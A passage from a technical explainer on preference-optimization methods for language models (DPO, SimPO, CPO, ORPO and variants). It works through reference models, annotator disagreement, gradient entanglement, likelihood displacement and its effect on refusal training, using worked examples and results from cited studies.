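The last term cancels within a pair, leaving the DPO loss. If we assume, as CPO does, that the reference gives every response the same probability, we get the entropy case again.

The scores $\beta \log \pi$ and $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ can both represent any preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, because such functions predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. Under mild conditions, every group of equivalent rewards contains one that we can write as $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, and Liu and colleagues prove the same for $\beta \log \pi$. The two methods can therefore fit the same preferences, but they produce different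 language models.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty in RLHF. It keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. An entropy bonus also discourages collapse, but it doesn't keep the policy close to that text.

### One set of preferences, two language models

Suppose the annotator follows the Luce rule with $p^* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ for responses A, B and C, while the reference model gives them probabilities $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$. The annotator prefers A to C with probability $0.6/0.7$, or 86%.

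With $\beta = 1$, a model trained on plain log probabilities recovers $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. For DPO, Dumoulin and colleagues prove that the lowest loss gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \cdot p^*(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

Here the products are 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05, and dividing them by their sum gives about $(0.46, 0.35, 0.19)$. DPO's implicit rewards for A and C are $\ln(0.46/0.2) = 0.84$ and $\ln(0.19/0.5) = -0.96$, and the difference of 1.79 again predicts that the annotator picks A 86% of the time. Both models fit the comparisons perfectly, but the DPO model writes C almost twice as often as the other model because the reference model gave C a probability of 0.5.

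| $\beta$ | Plain log probability: A, B, C | DPO: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.46, 0.35, 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.34, 0.26 | 0.26, 0.33, 0.41 |

The plain score recovers $p^*$ only when $\beta = 1$. A smaller $\beta$ concentrates the model's output on the annotator's favorite response, and a larger $\beta$ spreads it more evenly. With DPO, a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference, so C remains the most common response at $\beta = 4$ even though the annotator likes it least.

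Recovering $p^*$ may not be the right goal, because a model that matches this annotator exactly writes the worst response one time in ten. Dumoulin and colleagues say the plain log probability is the correct reward if one believes the annotator's distribution is the ideal language model. Most developers would rather the model write A nearly every time, which is a reason to choose a smaller $\beta$.

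The comparisons can't settle which score is right, because the same choices are consistent with both. Annotators may ignore fluency that all the responses share and judge only how much each one improves on the reference model, in which case their choices would follow DPO's rule and DPO would be the method that recovers $p^*$. In practice, which score to use depends on whether the reference model's tendency to produce C is a flaw or reflects something useful that the comparisons don't measure.

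### When annotators disagree

Preference datasets usually combine the choices of many people, but the theorem assumes a single hidden distribution. Dumoulin and colleagues illustrate the problem with one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. Each comparison goes to one of them at random, and the dataset doesn't record who answered. The trained model produces lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys.

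A simplified version with three drinks shows how this happens.

| Drink | First annotator | Second annotator | Average of the two | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iced | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.30 |
| Lukewarm | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Hot | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.405 | 0.30 |

When the choice is between lukewarm and iced, the first annotator picks lukewarm 19% of the time and the second picks it 95% of the time, so lukewarm wins 57% of these comparisons in the pooled data. By symmetry, it also wins 57% against hot. A model that assumes a single annotator therefore ranks lukewarm first and serves it 40% of the time, more than twice as often as either annotator's own distribution would. The pairwise data record which option won, but not that the second annotator picked lukewarm only to avoid iced.

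The same thing happened with text. Dumoulin and colleagues pooled 32,768 choices made by the short-sentence and long-sentence models from their length experiment. A third model, trained on this data, wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator did. When a single annotator favored both short and long sentences, the trained model correctly learned to write both and avoid medium-length ones.

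In the coffee experiment, they recovered both tastes by training two copies of the model together and assuming that each choice came from one of two annotators, without knowing which. This method didn't work in the sentence experiment, and it requires knowing the number of groups in advance. Recording who made each comparison would help, as would information that predicts how people's tastes divide. Going back to standard RLHF wouldn't solve the problem, because a separate Bradley-Terry reward model also assumes one scale of quality.

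### When the pairs cover few responses

The theorem also assumes that every pair can occur. In the sentence experiment, sentences could contain up to 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, so there were more than $10^{223}$ possible sequences. The experiment used only 32,768 comparisons. Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed the theorem in a much easier case, with the same number of comparisons spread over a single numerical scale.

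If annotators compare only A and B, the data show that A is twice as strong as B but don't determine how strong C is. Probabilities of $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $(0.02, 0.01, 0.97)$ for A, B and C fit the data equally well, although a model with the second set almost always writes C, which no one has judged.

DPO's reference model doesn't remove this gap. With $\beta = 1$ and the reference from the earlier example, the loss is lowest whenever A is 4/3 as likely as B, whatever the probability of C. The reference model affects the loss only through the responses in the training pairs. Standard RLHF instead computes the KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy, so if the policy starts producing C too often, C appears in the samples and the penalty applies. The two objectives have the same best policy in theory, but this difference means they can give different results when the data are sparse.

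It is still unclear why preference training works so well with so few comparisons. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that pretrained models already concentrate on sensible text, so the comparisons have far less to distinguish. They also suggest that training only needs to move the model in the right direction, not recover the full distribution, while something else keeps the model from drifting. The second suggestion fits the methods in use, which limit drift with a reference model, a likelihood term or a low learning rate.

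### How strongly should the reference model hold?

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the reference model by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with different values of $\beta$. A small $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response scored higher.

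| $\beta$ | Win rate (%) | Pairs ranked correctly by DPO's implicit reward (%) | Pairs ranked correctly by likelihood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 71.8 | 49.5 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 74.4 | 51.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 75.1 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 76.6 | 70.4 |

Loosening the constraint by lowering $\beta$ helped until it reached 0.01. Below that, the answers got worse even though both rankings kept improving. Tülu 2, a Llama 2 model, did best at 0.02, and its output broke down completely at 0.005. The usual setting at the time, 0.1, was too high for both models.

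The gap between the two accuracy columns is the mismatch that SimPO was designed to fix. Yuan, Yu and colleagues argue in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* that DPO's relative score weakens its updates too early when the reference model prefers the rejected response. Suppose the preferred response starts 3 points behind in summed log probability and training cuts the deficit to 1. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's relative score puts the preferred response 2 points ahead and gives the pair a weight of 0.12. A plain likelihood score still puts it 1 point behind and gives the pair a weight of 0.73.

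Removing the reference altogether didn't help in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They compared DPO with two other scores, using the best $\beta$ for each method. One was the plain summed log probability. The other was the response's probability given the prompt divided by its probability without the prompt, which, by Bayes' theorem, measures how well the response predicts the prompt.

| Score | Win rate (%) | Pairs ranked correctly by likelihood (%) | Average answer length | Best $\beta$ |
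|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.6 | 43.5 | 205 | |
| DPO | 16.3 | 60.5 | 359 | 0.01 |
| Plain summed log probability | 12.8 | 69.7 | 745 | 100 |
| Probability with and without the prompt | 13.6 | 60.2 | 389 | 0.01 |

The plain score produced the best model for ranking responses but the weakest of the three trained models for writing them, with answers twice as long as DPO's. Under the plain score, the probabilities of the token that ends a response were more extreme but differed less between preferred and rejected responses. The third score kept answers much shorter even though its baseline was computed without the prompt. Having some baseline for each response apparently matters more for length than having the usual one.

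The plain score works best with a $\beta$ of 100, which is surprisingly large. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra entropy helps prevent the model from breaking down. Another possible explanation is the shape of the loss. At $\beta = 100$, a pair's weight falls from 0.99 to 0.01 as the preferred response's score goes from 0.05 below the other's to 0.05 above it. The logistic loss then behaves almost like RRHF's hinge, which has no gradient once the pair is in the right order.

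These results suggest that a raw summed likelihood needs some kind of correction, and a reference model is one option. They don't show that methods need a reference model in general, because the plain score had neither CPO's likelihood term nor SimPO's length averaging. Meng and colleagues claim that matching the reward to generation and adding a margin removes the need for a reference, and SimPO outperformed DPO in their comparison, which did average over length.

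A reference model also provides only partial protection. DPO training lowered the probability of the end token by a factor of more than 10,000 on average, so answers grew longer. The KL constraint applies to whole responses, so it can allow extreme changes to a few tokens.

DPO can use a reference model other than the starting model. The formula for DPO's optimum multiplies the reference's probabilities by the annotator's, so a better reference should itself improve the result. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as references and found that the benefit depended on how well the reference matched the model being trained.

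| Model in training | Own starting model as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (7.6% before training) | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tülu 2 7B (8.5% before training) | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Each model gained from a reference in its own family. With the Mistral reference, Tülu 2 ended up worse than before training. When the reference suited the model, the best $\beta$ was 1.0 rather than 0.01 or 0.02, as expected if staying closer to a better reference helps. The family explanation is plausible but rests on four combinations of model and reference, and all the win rates come from one benchmark judged by a model.

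### Online training without a reference

If an entropy bonus justifies the reference-free score in theory, it might also replace the KL penalty in online reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Akgün tested this with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which learned to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A separate reward model scored each new summary. The training algorithm, RLOO, works without a value model. The compared runs used the rewards

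$$r(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $d(x,y)$ is, as in standard RLHF, how far the summary's log probability has risen above the reference model's figure.

The entropy bonus on the right is divided by length because a model could otherwise increase it just by writing longer summaries. Çağatan and Akgün tried six values of the bonus's coefficient, from 0.01 to 0.5, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

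| Model | KL penalty, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Stable | Over-optimized | Stable at $10^{-7}$, better than SFT |
| 2.8B | Stable | Over-optimized | Over-optimized at $10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-8}$, no better than SFT |
| 6.9B | Stable | Over-optimized | Stable at $10^{-7}$ |

Even the stable runs give little evidence that the entropy bonus helps. The 1B model did about as well at the lower learning rate with the coefficient set to zero, so the improvement came from the slower training. The bonus grew during training in the runs that went wrong and shrank in the stable ones.

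When a policy drifts, a KL penalty pulls it back toward the reference model, but an entropy bonus can push it further away. Suppose a model starts writing 50-token summaries in odd language, and its average log probability for them falls from -1 to -3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the entropy bonus rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If the reference model's average for these summaries is -5, a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$, summed over the 50 tokens, subtracts 5 from the reward. Limiting the size of each update doesn't fix the problem with the bonus. Çağatan and Akgün cut the algorithm's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 for the 2.8B model, but the model still over-optimized.

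They also reversed the sign, so that the reward increased with the likelihood the model assigned to a summary. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the 1B model now trained stably with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.05 its win rate was competitive with that of the KL-penalized run. This suggests that the entropy bonus itself contributed to the earlier failure, because if any added reward term would have destabilized training, this one should have too. The reward still included a separate reward model's score, unlike in loops where a model's own likelihood is the only signal.

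The reversed sign didn't help the 2.8B model at any tested setting. At 1B, small coefficients left training too unconstrained and large ones stalled it, while at 2.8B, small coefficients stalled training and large ones led to over-optimization. A single mechanism doesn't easily explain both patterns. Each setting had only one run, so chance may explain part of the difference between sizes, including why the 2.8B model was less stable than both the smaller and the larger one.

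The evidence is also limited to one task and one family of older models. An attempt to add Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset failed because the DPO baselines were unreliable. The overall finding still deserves some confidence because the 2.8B model failed with all six entropy coefficients, and online RRHF had also over-optimized without a KL penalty.

Offline SimPO often works well without a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün think that the fixed dataset and the target margin partly replace it. Training uses only existing responses, so it can't keep finding new text that exploits a reward model. They think the target margin replaces the pair-specific margin that a reference model gives DPO. When they trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the reference model's average log-probability gaps stayed within a narrow range, so a constant could roughly approximate them.

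The dataset is the more convincing part of this explanation, because SimPO beat DPO in Meng and colleagues' tests even with the margin set to zero. But fixed data alone don't prevent over-optimization. When Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B offline with SimPO at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which suits DPO, the model over-optimized at every margin, and larger margins made the problem worse. SimPO worked well at $2 \times 10^{-7}$. At least for this small model, a lower learning rate had to provide some of the restraint that DPO gets from its reference model.

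## Ranking, likelihood training and the falling probability of preferred answers

A ranking loss can keep falling while the preferred response becomes less likely. An SFT loss on that response can't, because the loss is the response's own negative log probability. The gradients show where the two kinds of training part. Leaving out length averaging, one update moves the model's weights in the direction

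$$\text{SFT: } \nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \qquad\quad \text{ranking: } c\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $c$ is the weight of the pair, including the factor $\beta$. SFT pushes one response up. A ranking loss pushes one up and the other down, and it constrains only the difference between them.

In this example, SimPO uses $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, which are within the range that Meng and colleagues recommend, and both responses have ten tokens.

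| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability, preferred response | -0.9 | -1.4 |
| Average log probability, rejected response | -1.1 | -2.4 |
| SimPO loss | 0.744 | 0.201 |
| SFT loss on the preferred response | 9 | 14 |

This is good progress as measured by the SimPO loss, even though the preferred response has become about 150 times less likely. The rejected response has become about 440,000 times less likely, so the gap between them has grown. The probability lost by both must have gone to other responses, and the loss has no term for those.

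### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, is an older way to use bad examples. It adds a loss of $-\log(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of text that the model should avoid. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of $\log p$ multiplied by $p/(1-p)$, so the downward push weakens as the bad text becomes less likely. If we use the typical per-token probability for $p$, the factor in the example falls from 0.50 to 0.10 as the rejected response's average log-probability drops from -1.1 to -2.4. The downward push in a ranking loss depends on the gap instead, so it can stay strong on a response that the model already almost never writes.

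A loss that adds an SFT term for the preferred response to an unlikelihood term for the rejected one would penalize the change in the table. With averages in place of sums, this loss rises from 1.305 to 1.495, because the fall in the preferred response's likelihood adds more to it than the fall in the rejected response's likelihood removes. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that this combination is exactly the alignment part of ASFT, one of the pointwise methods they compare.

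They also show that ORPO's ranking term equals the same combination plus a third quantity, and suggest that ORPO's separate SFT term may therefore be redundant. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't mean that the ranking term keeps the probability of the preferred response from falling. In the example, the ranking term falls from 0.547 to 0.266 because the third quantity more than offsets the rise in the other two. Protecting the preferred response also doesn't guarantee a better model. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the alignment terms alone after SFT, ASFT reached a length-controlled win rate of 16.4% on AlpacaEval 2, well below ORPO's 24.1%.

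### SFT as a ranking of one response against all others

SFT can itself be read as a ranking loss with a very long list. Suppose a judge looks at every response the model could write and picks the demonstration as the best. Under the Luce choice rule, with likelihood as the hidden strength, the loss for that choice is

$$-\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)} = -\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

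because the likelihoods of all responses add up to one. This is the SFT loss. SFT on one response therefore already lowers the total probability of all the others, though it doesn't choose which of them should lose most.

A related result concerns SPIN, a method that treats a human demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own sample as the rejected one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that a version of SPIN with a linear loss has the same average gradient as SFT. The part that pushes down the model's samples vanishes on average:

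$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Training lowers the probability of common samples often and of rare ones seldom, and these effects cancel exactly. A rejected response therefore adds to the training signal only if it isn't just a random sample, for example because a judge found it worse than another answer. The logistic loss also prevents this cancellation because it weights pairs differently.

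### Why the preferred response can fall

The ranking gradient includes an upward push on the preferred response, so it may seem strange that the response can become less likely. The reason is that both responses depend on the same weights. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the effect of one small update. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two summed log probabilities. For DPO, up to a common positive factor,

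$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx \langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ is large when weight changes that raise the probability of one response also raise the probability of the other. Lowering the probability of the rejected response then also pushes down the probability of the preferred one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. Three numerical examples cover the possible outcomes.

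| $\|g_w\|^2$ | $\|g_l\|^2$ | $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | -7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | -1 | -4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The gap widens in every row, as the loss requires, but both responses become less likely in the middle row and more likely in the bottom row. An increase in the rejected response's probability matters most in safety training, where the purpose may be to stop the model from producing that response.

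Ranking-based training often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses because the rejected response often has the larger gradient. When Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on summaries of Reddit posts, DPO and R-DPO tended to lower the log probabilities of both responses, and SimPO lowered the average log probabilities of both. CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, which include likelihood terms, raised the log probability of the preferred response.

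Shared wording is one source of entanglement. To isolate its effect, the same team trained GPT-2 with DPO to label the sentiment of short posts, with the correct label as the preferred response and the opposite label as the rejected one. Training raised the probability of the preferred response when each response was a single word, but lowered it when the word "sentiment" followed the label in both responses. A longer shared ending lowered it further.

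In a token-by-token analysis of pairs that differ by one word, the probability of the words before the difference hardly changes, and the differing word becomes more likely in the preferred response. The words after it become less likely, because the rejected response contains the same words in almost the same context, and training lowers their probability there. If the shared ending is long enough, these decreases outweigh the gain on the differing word, and the preferred response as a whole becomes less likely.

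Real preference data contain pairs like this. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pair from UltraFeedback in which the preferred and rejected answers are both simply "Female." In another, the answers differ by little more than a phrase identifying a character as the protagonist. The ranking loss is still designed to create a gap between such answers.

### Where the lost probability goes

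Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this fall in probability likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

To rule out shared wording and conflicts between examples, they trained on one prompt at a time with single-token answers. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred token, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and repeated this ten times per token pair. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before and after its largest drop.

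| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "no" and of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
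| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred word, such as one with a space in front or a lower-case first letter, which is harmless. When both answers meant nearly the same thing, much of it went to words with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to agree with the statement.

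This happens because of how a language model computes token probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, called its unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of its unembedding with the hidden embedding. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores.

A one-dimensional model can reproduce the effect. Its dimension runs from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at -2, "No" at -1 and "Yes" at +1, and training can change only the hidden embedding. Raising the score of "No" relative to "Never" then means moving the embedding in the direction of their difference, $-1 - (-2) = +1$, which is the affirmative direction. A step of size one changes the score of "No" by -1, "Never" by -2 and "Yes" by +1.

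| Token | Position | Probability at the start | After a ranking step | After an SFT step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | -1 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Never | -2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The ranking step worked as intended, raising "No" from 7 times to 19 times as likely as "Never". But both words are negative, so their shared meaning cancelled out of the difference, leaving only the direction in which "No" is less negative than "Never". "Yes" is further in that direction than either word.

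SFT on "No" moves the embedding toward the position of "No" and away from the probability-weighted average position of the three tokens, which is -0.7. The step is therefore $-1 - (-0.7) = -0.3$. It raises "No" and lowers "Yes", but it also raises "Never", which is the side effect on rejected answers that ORPO was designed to correct.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, and training also changes the token vectors. Razin and colleagues prove that the main pattern still holds in a simplified model that treats hidden embeddings as directly trainable. With single-token answers, the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors align best with the difference between the preferred and rejected vectors. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues could prove that a single preferred token always gains because their theorem holds the hidden embedding fixed and trains only the last layer, which rules out the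 mechanism that raised "Yes" in the example.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

The same thing can happen with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, to refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. Each model generated two answers per request, and a judge model labeled each as a refusal or non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both were the same kind, the preferred answer was chosen using a small reward model.

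Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on held-out requests. The training data never favored a harmful answer over a refusal, and the experiment didn't reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't be the cause. In most pairs, training reduced the probability of one of the refusals, and this made the models less likely to refuse in general.

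Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs do this. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model produces along the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. If $H_w = (2, 1)$ and $H_l = (3, 1)$, the score is $7 - 5 = 2$, which indicates a high risk of displacement. If $H_l = (0, 2)$ instead, the score is $2 - 5 = -3$. Computing the score requires one pass of the model over the data and no training.

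They tested the score on UltraFeedback by training on groups of 512 pairs from different points in its range. The likelihood of preferred responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in those with the lowest scores. Neither edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, nor the similarity of the two responses' final hidden embeddings predicted displacement. Pairs with different wording can still be close in the model's internal representation, so a developer can't reliably find the risky ones by comparing their text.

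Longer rejected responses get higher CHES scores because a model's hidden embeddings mostly point in similar directions, so the extra tokens add more positive terms. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered with a length-normalized version of the score. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to DPO on the full dataset also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less.

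Discarding 95% of a dataset is a serious drawback, and the method worked only when Razin and colleagues kept no more than about 15% of the pairs. The loss is easier to accept in a narrow task such as refusal than in general chat training, where the discarded pairs may help a model learn fine distinctions of quality. A developer can also keep the probability of preferred answers from falling by collecting pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. When Razin and colleagues used human-labeled answers from a varied set of models, the preferred answers became more likely and refusals didn't drop.

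### When displacement is harmless

If a preferred response becomes less likely because the model has shifted probability to equally good wordings, users are no worse off. Razin and colleagues think this is probably common in general chat training, since DPO improves chat models even though displacement is widespread.

A fall in the preferred response's probability can even be desirable if both responses came from a weak model, because the preferred one is only the better of the two and a trained model should be able to improve on both. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues distinguish this case from those where the preferred response is close to ideal, such as a correct solution to a math problem, working code or an answer by a much stronger model. In those cases, a lower probability means that the model is less likely to respond as the data show it should.

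A developer therefore can't tell from the preferred response's probability alone whether training is going wrong, but can check by sampling new answers to see what has replaced the preferred ones. In the refusal experiment, the judge model could easily classify the new answers because each one either refused or didn't. Open-ended answers have no such simple categories, and Razin and colleagues don't establish where the probability goes in general.

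### What a likelihood term does

The most common remedy is the likelihood term that CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF include. The entanglement formulas show how it works. Let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the strengths with which the complete loss pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues show that

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx d_w \|g_w\|^2 - d_l \langle g_w, g_l \rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx d_w \langle g_w, g_l \rangle - d_l \|g_l\|^2,$$

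up to the learning rate. DPO has $d_w = d_l = c$. A likelihood term with weight $\lambda$ changes only the upward push, to $d_w = c + \lambda$.

In the row of the earlier table where both responses fell in likelihood, the squared gradients were 4 and 9 and the inner product was 5. With these values, the preferred response rises if $d_w/d_l$ is above 1.25, and the rejected response falls if the ratio is below 1.8. With $c = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, the ratio is 1.5, so the preferred response rises and the rejected one falls. But the ranking loss reduces $c$ as the gap grows, while $\lambda$ stays the same. Once $c$ has dropped to 0.1, the ratio is 3.5 and the rejected response rises almost as fast as the preferred one. A fixed likelihood term therefore gradually turns preference training into SFT, which tends to make rejected answers more likely too.

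The effect of an SFT term also depends on whether it averages or sums the log probability over tokens. In the SimPO example, the ranking loss fell by 0.543 while the preferred answer's average log probability fell by 0.5. An SFT term on the average log probability would need a weight of more than 1.09 for that change to increase the total loss. If the term used the sum over ten tokens, a weight of 0.11 would be enough. The same coefficient in two papers can therefore give the SFT term very different strengths.

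Experiments with the term point in different directions, largely because they measure different things:

- In the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, keeping the term after a separate SFT stage hurt ASFT as well as ORPO, lowering ASFT's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.4% to 11.4%.
- In the SimPO study, the methods with likelihood terms kept most of Llama 3's accuracy on grade-school math, while DPO and SimPO lost a large part of it.
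- In the refusal experiment, the term stopped the harmful displacement without removing the pairs that caused it.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, name Meta's Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models whose preference training added a scaled SFT loss, partly to preserve the desired format of answers. These models went through complete training pipelines, so their success is only weak evidence of what the SFT loss contributed.

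SimPO is the main evidence against treating the likelihood term as necessary. Meng and colleagues report that models trained without it stayed close to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. However, the loss of math accuracy suggests that staying close on average doesn't protect every ability. A likelihood term seems most useful when the preferred answers are correct solutions or demonstrations that the model should reproduce. It is less useful when they are merely the better of two samples, especially if the model has just been through SFT.

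### Acting only on the pairs that need it

Two variants of DPO try to protect the preferred response more selectively. DPO-Positive, by Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty only if the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. In the form that Yuan, Zeng and colleagues give, with $s$ for summed log probability, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta[(s_w - s_w^{\text{ref}}) - (s_l - s_l^{\text{ref}})] - \lambda \max(0,\, s_w^{\text{ref}} - s_w)\big).$$

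In the ten-token example, the preferred sum falls by 5 and the rejected sum falls by 13, so the gap grows by 8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ordinary DPO loss drops from 0.693 to 0.371. Adding the penalty with $\lambda = 0.2$ subtracts 1 inside the logistic function and raises the loss to 0.798, above its starting value, so training no longer favors this change. Unlike a standard likelihood term, the penalty disappears once the preferred response is back at its starting probability, so it doesn't keep training the model to copy that response.

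DPO-Shift weakens the downward push instead. It multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below one:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(s_w - s_w^{\text{ref}}) - f\beta(s_l - s_l^{\text{ref}})\big).$$

In the entanglement formulas, this makes $d_w/d_l$ equal to $1/f$. In the same example, with squared gradient norms of 4 and 9, $f$ must be between about 0.56 and 0.8 for the preferred response to become more likely and the rejected one less likely. If $f$ is larger, the preferred response's probability still falls, and if it is smaller, the rejected response's probability rises.

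Yang and colleagues prove that DPO-Shift involves a trade-off. Compared with one step of DPO, one step of DPO-Shift changes the preferred response's log probability by $(1-f)u_1$ and a smoothed measure of ranking accuracy by $(1-f)u_2$. Here $u_1$ is a weighted average of the gradient inner products over pairs, and $u_2$ is a similar average with the rejected response's squared gradient norm subtracted from each inner product. For a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, the contribution to $u_1$ was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, and the contribution to $u_2$ was negative for 81.7%. On most pairs, DPO-Shift therefore keeps more probability on the preferred response than DPO does but separates it less clearly from the rejected one.

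For the other 28.6% of pairs, the gradients didn't point in similar directions, so weakening the downward push doesn't benefit the preferred response. Using a single $f$ for the whole dataset is therefore a compromise, and Yang and colleagues recommend values close to one. They report better MT-Bench scores than DPO with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. MT-Bench distinguishes poorly between preference methods, so the evidence for the method's value is weaker than the evidence for what it does, which comes from the theory and the measured probabilities.

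### When the likelihood is too high

Pushing the preferred response's likelihood as high as possible does not necessarily produce a better model. Shi and colleagues tested this with two of Cohere's Command R models, of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They trained with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each, and tracked the average log probability of held-out preferred responses throughout training. They used a separate reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other systems.

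In the best models, the likelihood of preferred responses and the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected ones were usually in the middle of their range, not at the top. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps went together with worse answers after about 1,000 steps. Shi and colleagues call this problem likelihood over-optimization. A curve with a peak fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability about 25% more closely than a straight line, measured by the typical error. A curve always fits at least as well as a line, but an improvement this large at both model sizes suggests that the relation is curved. Answer length doesn't appear to explain it, since it had no significant correlation with likelihood.

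They attribute the peak to diversity. Models that gave the preferred responses somewhat less probability wrote more varied answers and, up to a point, did better on new prompts. Models with higher likelihoods did better on two sets of factual questions, where there is usually one correct answer and variety doesn't help. The evidence is correlational, though, because changing $\beta$ alters much more than diversity. All the win probabilities also came from one reward model.

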